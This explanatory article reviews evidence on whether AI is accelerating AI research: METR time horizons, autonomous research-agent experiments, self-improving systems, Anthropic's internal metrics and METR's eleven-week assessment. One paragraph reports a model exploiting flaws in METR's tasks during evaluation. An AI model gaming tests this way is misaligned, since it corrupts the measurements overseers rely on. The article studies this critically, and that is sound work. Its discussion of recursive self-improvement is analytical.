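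People may have spent more money on finding security flaws, or AI may be better at that kind of work. Companies also have good reason to keep better training methods secret, and Anthropic has limited how much its public Claude Fable 5 model helps with building frontier AI. The flat series are therefore evidence against a large acceleration in public algorithm research by August 2026, but only weak evidence about research inside the laboratories. Anthropic has separately reported on its own pace.

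Counting papers won't measure research effort in the way that Ho and Whitfill's method requires if AI makes papers easier to write. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, found that the number of papers had grown fastest in AI, while papers did not seem to contain more figures, tables or theorems than before.

### When AI does the research

There is no recorded period in which research labour grew a hundredfold while the supply of chips stayed the same. Jones built his equation for economies where the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year. It predicts almost instant progress if a huge number of automated researchers is suddenly added, even though some experiments have to wait for the results of others. In a July 2026 report summarised in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell argues that the difficulty of dividing up research and combining the results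 could limit progress even with millions of automated researchers.

Past data also describe human researchers, so they can't show how much more a smarter AI system would discover, or whether it would need fewer experiments than people. Either advantage could push the true *r* well above the historical estimates, while the limits on computing power could push it well below.

Ho and Whitfill therefore want experiments, such as giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they discover. Cunningham and colleagues suggest running a cheaper version with AI systems instead of human researchers, or asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. The most informative test would check whether methods found on small models still work in a full-size training run, but only a few companies can afford such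 a run.

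## What experiments show about AI systems doing AI research

Ho and Whitfill call for experiments that measure how much faster research goes with more labour or more chips. So far, researchers have mostly tested how much of the work AI systems can do, which is a simpler question. METR's RE-Bench (2024) gave AI agents and human experts the same seven machine-learning engineering problems. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts, but with 32 hours the experts scored twice as high as the agents. In OpenAI's PaperBench (2025), agents had to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and the best one earned about 21% of the marks. Models have since improved so much that these scores are out of date, but METR later used RE-Bench problems in its best-known measurement, the time horizon.

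### How long a task AI can finish

An AI system's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it finishes half the time, with length meaning how long a human expert takes. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. The curve has roughly this form:

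P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

*P* is the agent's chance of success at a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *b* sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 40 hours and *b* is 1, the agent succeeds at 91% of four-hour tasks and 9% of 400-hour tasks. Its success rate is at least 80% only on tasks of ten hours or less.

The horizon measures task difficulty, and an agent usually finishes its successful tasks several times faster than a person would. The people in the comparison are new to each task, like a new hire or a contractor, so an employee who knows the project would often be faster. The 50% success rate is an average, and an agent's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about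 a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Between 2019 and 2025, the longest time horizon, meaning the length of task an AI system can finish as measured by how long it takes a person, doubled about every seven months. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase per year.

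An intelligence explosion would shorten doubling times, but so could a rapid increase in spending on reinforcement learning. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written when growth had already reached about tenfold a year, predicted that the pace would drop back in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable part of developers' spending on computing. It had not dropped back by November 2026. Even so, the trend can't show how much of the progress came from AI, because people were also spending more on chips and doing much of the research.

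The horizons of the best models are uncertain, mainly because METR has few tasks that are long enough. When METR (2026) expanded its test in January, it raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but it had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. Human times in the November version are also mostly estimates. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

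Cheating makes the problem worse. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in some of the tasks when METR tested it. The model's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, 71 hours if it left them out and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of the three figures reliable.

The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a consistent error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. The analysis could not rule out that METR used stronger people to time the harder tasks, which would bias the trend.

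It is less clear how much more capable an AI system becomes when its time horizon doubles. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. A rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. So the time horizon can't simply be used as a measure of *A* in the growth equations, and its doubling time doesn't show whether *p* is above or below 1.

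Most of METR's tasks are also tidier than real research, with clear instructions and a program that scores the result. When METR judged agents' work as a whole, performance dropped substantially. The November update therefore includes some tasks that call for judgment, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes. In one, AI models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers to use. The researchers found none of the designs useful, but they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

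### Six days to write a paper

The NeurIPS experiment that Salvaggio cites is a much longer test of judgment. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a study from Princeton, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions, gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers so that they could not look up the answers. The researchers who wrote those papers graded the results as if reviewing for NeurIPS.

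The two research questions were how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt, and how to detect when a model built for tables of data receives data unlike any it has processed before. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credits for chips, and full access to the web. On a scale from 1 to 6, one paper scored 2 and the other 1, and both scores were clear rejections.

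The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. They got past every technical obstacle themselves except one software bug, which the researchers fixed. When Kirgis and colleagues surveyed their collaborators beforehand, nine of the eleven who answered the relevant question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

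The agents started with ideas much like those of the human researchers, but dropped them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. Because they tried their most ambitious ideas first, they were left with the weakest ones. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other agent tried a few ways of detecting unfamiliar data from the model's internal workings and, when those failed, concluded that it couldn't be done.

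The researchers gave each agent an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper, and it did not recommend acceptance in any round of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed a better experiment. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Their papers also exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have been enough for rejection without review.

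Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew they were grading an AI's work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. But repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software produced similar failures, so the failures were probably not specific to one model or its tools. More capable models have come out since. The result is good evidence about how a mid-2026 agent performs when working alone on a hard question, but weaker evidence about what a researcher could get from the same agent by stepping in after the first five hours.

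### AI researchers with a measurable goal

AI agents did much better in Anthropic's experiment with automated alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes how agents worked on ten known failures that already have public tests, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents proposed training methods and data, retrained small open models and tried to improve several safety scores at once without making the models much less capable.

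The agents' best methods reduced the failures significantly and beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. They also worked on a test that the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger, which makes it less likely that the agents had merely learned to game the scores. Starting the agents with human ideas did not improve their results.

The word "well-characterized" in the title is an important limit, because someone had already recognised each failure and built a test for it. The experiment shows that agents can find good remedies for such failures, but it gives little information about whether they could discover a new kind of failure or notice that a test had stopped measuring the right thing.

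That sort of decision depends on research taste, the ability to judge which problems and methods are worth pursuing. In *TASTE*, Hasan Baig, Hailey Joren and Joe Benton (August 2026) showed AI models 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and asked which of each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' verdicts 60% of the time, which with so few pairs is barely distinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers estimated that people would agree 77% of the time.

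*IdeaTaste* (2026) tests whether models can come up with good research proposals. Six models read the literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with human papers from 2026. The models chose the same tasks and general methods as people but rarely the same concrete approaches. Experts who did not know which proposals came from AI gave the lowest ratings to those whose ideas appeared in no human paper, which suggests that the models did not simply have different good ideas. However, nobody had carried out the AI proposals, so the experts were guessing about what would work.

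AI models are quickly getting better at choosing experiments, which is one kind of research taste. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this skill by giving models a fixed research problem. The same separate AI agent wrote the code for every model, so the models' programming skill could not affect the comparison. They measured performance with a compute multiplier, which is 2 for a model that needs half as much computing power as the best human expert to reach the same score. The multiplier for frontier models doubled every 14 months from 2023 to December 2025 and has since doubled about every three months.

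This bears on the dispute about whether thinking can replace computing power. If the skill carries over to frontier-scale research, a research workforce that chooses its experiments twice as well can make as much progress as one with twice the chips. But the 95% interval for the recent doubling time runs from 1.7 to 5.0 months, which is anywhere from a more than hundredfold to a fivefold improvement per year. TasteVal also supplies both the problem and the score, so a model could do very well on it and still choose poor problems.

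### Why a score makes so much difference

Epoch AI found an acceleration in AI abilities. It was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where automatic checks can provide scores that help developers train models, and it may not extend to work that is harder to check.

A score also helps an agent while it works, because it can make up for poor judgment. If one idea in a hundred is good and a quick test can identify it, an agent that tries 300 ideas at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one good one. Without such a test, the agent has to judge the ideas itself and can easily discard a good one after a badly designed experiment, as the agents in the NeurIPS study seem to have done.

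People have also done part of the research before a scored task begins. They have decided that the problem matters, worked out what would count as solving it and removed whatever would make the result ambiguous. In ordinary work the AI system has to do some of this. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two newest, which lead its index of AI capabilities. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's test with those that OpenAI and Google measured on their employees' tasks. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long. The ratios depend on a rough conversion between different tests, and some of the employees' tasks may have been impossible for anyone, but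 those problems alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

AI reviewers might eventually provide the missing score. If they could judge research reliably, developers could use their verdicts to train AI systems to do better research. In the NeurIPS experiment, AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but they listed fatal objections alongside trivial ones. Kirgis and colleagues point out that their experiment can't show whether AI reviewers are reliable, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. The results from TASTE are not encouraging on this point.

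Poor judgment would slow a software-driven intelligence explosion more if AI progress depends heavily on open-ended research, and Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much it does. If Clark is right that the field mostly advances by scaling things up and fixing what breaks, agents with today's strengths could do a large part of the work. But Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the efficiency gains they could account for to the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and data. If future progress also depends on a few changes of that size, agents that excel at tuning existing methods may run out of gains and have to wait for someone to have a better idea.

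### Randomised trials with programmers

Tests of AI systems working alone leave out what happens when people use them. To study this, METR ran a randomised trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 real tasks from projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

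Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The 95% interval ran from 2% to 39% longer, so the slowdown was fairly well established for these developers, but its size was not. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by about 20%. This is a good reason to be careful with the speed-ups that staff at AI companies report for their own work.

METR began a second trial later in 2025 but ran into problems. In its February update, METR (2026) estimated that AI now reduced the time taken by 18% for developers who had also been in the first trial and by 4% for newly recruited developers. These reductions are equivalent to uplifts of about 1.2 and 1.04. Both intervals include no effect, and the first runs from 38% less time to 9% more.

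*METR's developer productivity research* (2026) criticises posts that cited the 18% as proof of a productivity boost, since METR itself considered the data too compromised. Some developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks they did not want to risk having to do without it. AI probably helped a lot with those tasks, so the trial would tend to understate its benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part.

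The first trial had a milder version of the same problem. One participant kept some tasks out of the study because they felt too important or daunting to do without AI, and others because they were large, open-ended and hard to define (*I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*). AI might have saved more time on those tasks.

Timing tasks has also become less useful because a developer may now set several agents to work on different tasks and check on each occasionally, which makes it unclear how long any one task took. METR concluded that late-2025 AI probably did speed up these developers, by an amount it could not measure, and started to redesign the study. A trial could assign people or teams to work with or without AI for months, but it would have to find some willing to work without it. Even a perfect result would measure only how much AI helps with programming.

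### Systems that rewrite their own code

In a few experiments, the AI system works on something that affects its own performance, which comes closer to the loop Good described. How much each experiment shows about runaway improvement depends on which parts the system could change.

In 2025, Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced the Darwin Gödel Machine, named after a hypothetical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Their system tests changes on programming tasks instead of requiring proof. It starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and the code that gives it tools and instructions. The agent edits its own code to create a new version, which the system then tests. The system keeps working versions in an archive and chooses among them for the next round of changes. It can return to an older version that looked unpromising,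 so one bad change doesn't end the search.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test made from real software bugs, up from 20% at the start. Its changes included better tools for editing files. There is some evidence that the gains compounded, since the improvement was smaller when the original agent made all the changes and better agents could not help produce their successors.

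But the language model never changed, and neither, as Kirgis and colleagues note, did some parts of the search process. Better tools can only draw out the ability that a fixed model already has, so this kind of self-improvement must level off unless somebody also improves the model. The experiment did not run long enough to show where that would happen. It also depended on SWE-bench to measure progress, and it helped that the tested skill, fixing code, was so close to the skill needed to make the next change.

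Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) has had more practical effect. It uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program, scores each new version automatically and builds on the best ones. One of the programs it produced schedules work in Google's data centres and recovers, on average, 0.7% of the company's computing power worldwide. AlphaEvolve also made a kernel used in training Gemini 23% faster, which shortened the training by 1%. The overall gain was much smaller because the kernel must have accounted for only about a twentieth of the training time, an example of Amdahl's law.

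AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so speeding up Gemini's training completes a feedback loop, though a slow and weak one. People chose the problems and wrote the scoring programs, and the models did not change during the search. The DeepMind researchers described the gains as moderate and said the feedback to the next version took months. If each generation sped up training by another 1%, doubling the training speed would take about 70 generations. The savings are worth a great deal of money to Google, but they do not suggest runaway self-improvement.

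The AI Scientist, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, automates more of the research process but improves itself less. It comes up with an idea, runs the experiments and writes the paper. In 2025, Sakana submitted three papers written by the second version to a workshop at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. One scored above the threshold for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as agreed in advance. The language models and the procedure stayed the same from one project to the next, so a successful paper did not make the system any better at writing another.

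Acceptance is also weak evidence of quality. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also generate many papers cheaply and mention only the ones that are accepted.

None of these projects needed, for its own purposes, the care it takes to tell a loop that compounds from one lucky improvement. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* sets out some useful conditions for doing so. The same run has to produce several improvements in a row, and every version has to be tested with the same budget, so that a system can't look better just by using more computing power. The gains have to carry over to tasks that weren't used to choose the improvements. Finally, the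 resulting agent has to compete with a good one that people built, because large gains are easy from a weak starting point.

In recent experiments, AI agents have also begun to change the models themselves. *RSI Arena* (2026) gave ten frontier models six days each and equal budgets to post-train the same base model, then compared the results using 20 benchmarks and human ratings. The agents could manage the whole process, but they used similar recipes. Salvaggio worried that copies of one model would converge on the same ideas, and here even models from different developers did so to some extent.

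In most such experiments, one AI system does the research and a different one is improved. *RSIGym* (2026) has agents such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra improve a smaller open model or the software around it, and the smaller model does not then take over the research. The exception is a single case study in which Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, works on improving itself with a budget of $500.

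## What measurements inside AI companies show

A loop with a $500 budget is a poor guide to one that runs through an entire frontier developer. Only the companies hold the records of the larger loop, and outsiders seldom see them. TIME called an October report on how companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are working towards self-improving AI "a rare look" (Perrigo, 2026, *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*). Anthropic has published many figures about itself, and from August to October 2026 it also let METR examine its internal data.

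### Counting code

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before the company previewed its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic counts the lines in production that it can trace to Claude. People typed less than a fifth of the total, because the remaining lines also include code that ordinary programs generate and code by Claude that the tracing misses.

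This share measures how much of the code Claude wrote, not how fast the work went. It could reach 100% without the work going any faster if engineers took as long to specify and check each of Claude's lines as they once took to write it.

Output per engineer is more informative. At Anthropic it stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, and in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. According to Infobae's October 2026 article on Anthropic's securities filing, daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. If both figures count the same thing, code output rose more than fivefold in a single quarter, though nobody claims that research sped up by that much.

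Kwa (2026), a note by a METR researcher, estimates what the eightfold rise implies for research as a whole. In the simplest version:

uplift = M^β

*M* is the factor by which code output rose, and β is the share of researchers' time spent coding before AI. If *M* is 8, β is a half and AI helps with nothing else, the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. If AI also makes the other half of the work 1.3 times as fast, the uplift is 3.2.

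The formula assumes that researchers still spend half their time on code. They might now spend less, because other work holds them back, or more, because coding has become so productive. Kwa found that this makes little difference with the older figure, eight. The uplift stays between 2.75 and 2.91 across a wide range of assumptions about how well extra code can replace other work. But this stability is a coincidence of using eight. With the newer figure, 45, the same range of assumptions gives an uplift anywhere from about 3.7 to 12, so the newer figure is less informative than the older one.

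AI may also have made the code longer. In METR's trial of early 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is padded to a similar degree, and AI speeds up routine code more than critical code, Kwa's estimate falls to about 2. Some of the new code may also be barely useful. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years, but no one would have spent that long on it, so the fixes were worth less to Anthropic than four years of an engineer's time. Kwa settles on an uplift of around 2.5 from coding agents alone, and says others at METR disagree.

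Kwa converts uplift into the overall pace of research with a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In the formula, the pace of research equals labour to the power 0.55 times computing capacity to the power 0.45. If the supply of chips stays fixed, an uplift of 2.8 makes research about 1.8 times as fast.

### Asking the staff and testing Claude

Anthropic's other well-known figure comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 research employees. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt argues that a fourfold gain would mean Anthropic was indifferent between keeping its AI tools and having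 all its technical staff work four times as fast without them, including in meetings and while thinking. He considered that very unlikely.

Anthropic used an earlier staff survey, which was even weaker evidence, in a February 2026 risk report to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that the survey provided little evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing could influence the replies. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but partly because of evidence that had appeared since.

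Tests don't rely on self-assessment, but they cover narrower skills. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code run about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast. The result depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against treating it as a speed-up of real training. Such gains can be much smaller in practice, as they were with AlphaEvolve's faster kernel for Gemini.

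Anthropic also tested Claude's judgment, using 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. Claude saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, then compared that step with the researcher's. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's step better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64%. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was strong, the models' steps were rated better only about 20% of the time. So if researchers take a wrong turn at one decision in five, a model like Mythos Preview would propose the better step at roughly 29% of all decisions.

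Claude did best on a research project with a clear score. The problem was how well a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

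In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, so any blind spot they have about research could affect both the work and its rating. The share also doesn't measure how much faster the research is going. If Claude finished that 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. The rise since February is more striking than the August level, provided the models rated both months in the same way.

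OpenAI's public claim is vaguer. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes the company as seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement" in today's systems. Under a broad definition, this is true of any developer whose AI tools help build its next model.

Companies that sell AI have an interest in showing that it makes skilled people several times faster. Tom's Hardware points out that nobody had audited Anthropic's June figures, which appeared days after the company filed to go public. Fortune (2026) put the company's value at almost $1 trillion at the time. But Anthropic also has a reason to report low figures, because its safety policy imposes consequences if the pace of progress doubles.

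Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, and that its tests were losing their ability to register further gains (Benzinga, 2026). It was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate of the speedup was just below 2 and it called a figure above 2 plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR, which saw the private version, calculated a 1.97-fold speedup in progress from one of Anthropic's own indicators.

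### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The fullest outside examination of a frontier developer's pace of progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR did the work. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The evaluators did not ask to try the unreleased models themselves.

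Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). But Brinsa notes that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. An index point has no natural size, and combining many tests into one scale requires an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Other reasonable assumptions give ratios from 1.1, which is barely an acceleration, to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

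With public models alone, the rise could have been a single jump at Mythos Preview, since Claude Opus 4.7, released later, scored close to the old trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Mythos Preview may have belonged to a new class of larger models, in which case the jump came partly from extra computing power and might not last. METR was also able to include internal models, dating each by the day most employees gained access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made the single-jump explanation hard to sustain.

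When METR included models from all developers in the analysis, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR offers two possible reasons: the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises the opposite worry, that Anthropic tunes its models more heavily to the tests it uses internally, which would inflate Anthropic's index. Outsiders could check this by running new tests on the same models, if Anthropic gave them access.

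Anthropic's recent progress may also look faster by comparison because its progress before late 2025 was relatively slow. Part of that earlier period came before reasoning models were common. Epoch AI found that scores for reasoning models jumped once and then rose two to three times as fast as those for other models. A company that switched to reasoning models would therefore progress faster even if AI did none of its research.

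### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration.

If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, then without AI the company would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace, and AI multiplies that by about 1.7. This effect is smaller than the headline figure but larger than some specialists had expected. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

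Anthropic's staff did not agree on the causes either. Brinsa reports that one researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal emoji polls on the messaging service Slack, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated that as very loose evidence.

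The interviews suggest that people still run the process of improving AI models. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

### The evidence Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) highlights METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding bears directly on whether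 progress could run away, but the public can't examine the analysis behind it.

Publishing the redacted evidence in full might not settle the matter either. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to weigh it. But METR had no control over which facts the public would see, and midway through the work Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

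METR disclosed two pressures on its independence. One team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and turned it down, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access to a company if it criticised that company's redactions.

The study also covers only one company. In August, METR searched public data and found no clear acceleration in algorithm research, which could mean that Anthropic is unusual, that the gains are secret, or that the index exaggerates them.

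### Why twice the pace might take tenfold faster researchers

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers if overall progress has doubled. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. The calculation treats the index as a measure of effective compute, so progress comes from both better software and larger training runs.

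If training computation keeps growing at its old rate, software has to supply all the extra growth. If software used to supply half of total growth, it must now improve three times as fast for total growth to double. If it used to supply two-thirds, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. Because AI may not have caused the whole acceleration, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, and that the supply of those chips has not sped up. Labour must then rise by the square of the gain in software progress, or 4 to 9 times. The weight of labour makes a large difference to this step:

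| Weight of labour in research | Labour needed for 2 times the software progress | For 2.5 times | For 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-third | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| One-half (Cotra) | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| 0.55 (Greenblatt's formula) | 3.5 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| Two-thirds | 2.8 | 4 | 5.2 |

Finally, Cotra allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping the new pace takes a growing amount of labour. For example, if research effort had to double every year to sustain the old pace, it has to quadruple every year to sustain twice that pace. After six months, effort must be 1.4 times what the old trend would have provided. If labour alone fills the gap and has half the weight, it must double again, which would turn 4 to 9 into 8 to 18. Cotra settles on about 10 and calls it very uncertain.

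A tenfold uplift here means that each researcher does ten days' work in a day, which would achieve more than having ten times as many researchers.

Cotra notes that the result is close to the figure of 12 from the Slack polls, but this is only mild support because the developers in METR's 2025 trial misjudged their own speed so badly. The assumptions about how much progress has sped up, and how much of that is due to AI, matter more. If AI accounts for only 80% of a doubling, and the other causes also worked through software, AI has roughly doubled software progress. The labour needed is then about 4, before the allowance for harder ideas. If overall progress has sped up only 1.4 times, as in the analysis with all developers' models, the same steps give about 3 even if AI caused all of the speed-up, which is close to Kwa's estimate from lines of code.

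Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the assumption about chips. If AI made researchers much faster, Anthropic would have a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation, but experiments can use a separate and growing supply. If labour and experimental computing power both double, research doubles, so a threefold gain in software progress needs a threefold gain in both, not a ninefold gain in labour alone. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is below 50%. Greenblatt's weights give a similar result, since they assign labour 55% of the credit for what the two inputs achieve together, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. The argument is plausible, but it infers what Anthropic did from its incentives, and a yearly figure for the company's experimental computing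 would be much better evidence.

The same unknown affects what the result implies about an intelligence explosion. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) reasons that only labour has accelerated, so a doubled pace rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of chips would hold research back. If Tadepalli is right, the supply of chips for experiments accelerated too, and the result rules out much less. Even without that objection, Davidson considers the evidence for an explosion moderate, because chips could still become the limit later.

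Cunningham and colleagues used the fourfold figure from Anthropic's staff and found the software loop too weak to sustain itself. A tenfold uplift would also change their estimate. Over the same 16 index points, it would be a gain of about 15% per point, right at their threshold for a self-sustaining loop. If the models behind the tenfold figure were 20 points ahead instead, the gain would be 12% per point, below the threshold.

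## What researchers expect: surveys and forecasts

Few people have seen the best evidence about how fast AI research is accelerating, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Surveys and interviews can also show what people close to the work think, but the answers depend heavily on who takes part and how the questions are worded.

The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group that has repeatedly questioned researchers who publish at leading machine-learning conferences. In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 of them to imagine that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For two years after that point, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all tasks and a 20% chance of explosive technological improvement worldwide.

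Respondents also rated the argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, a majority thought there was at least an "about even chance" that this argument was broadly correct. This sounds much more confident than 10% or 20%, partly because the question allowed more time and the majority includes everyone who chose the middle answer.

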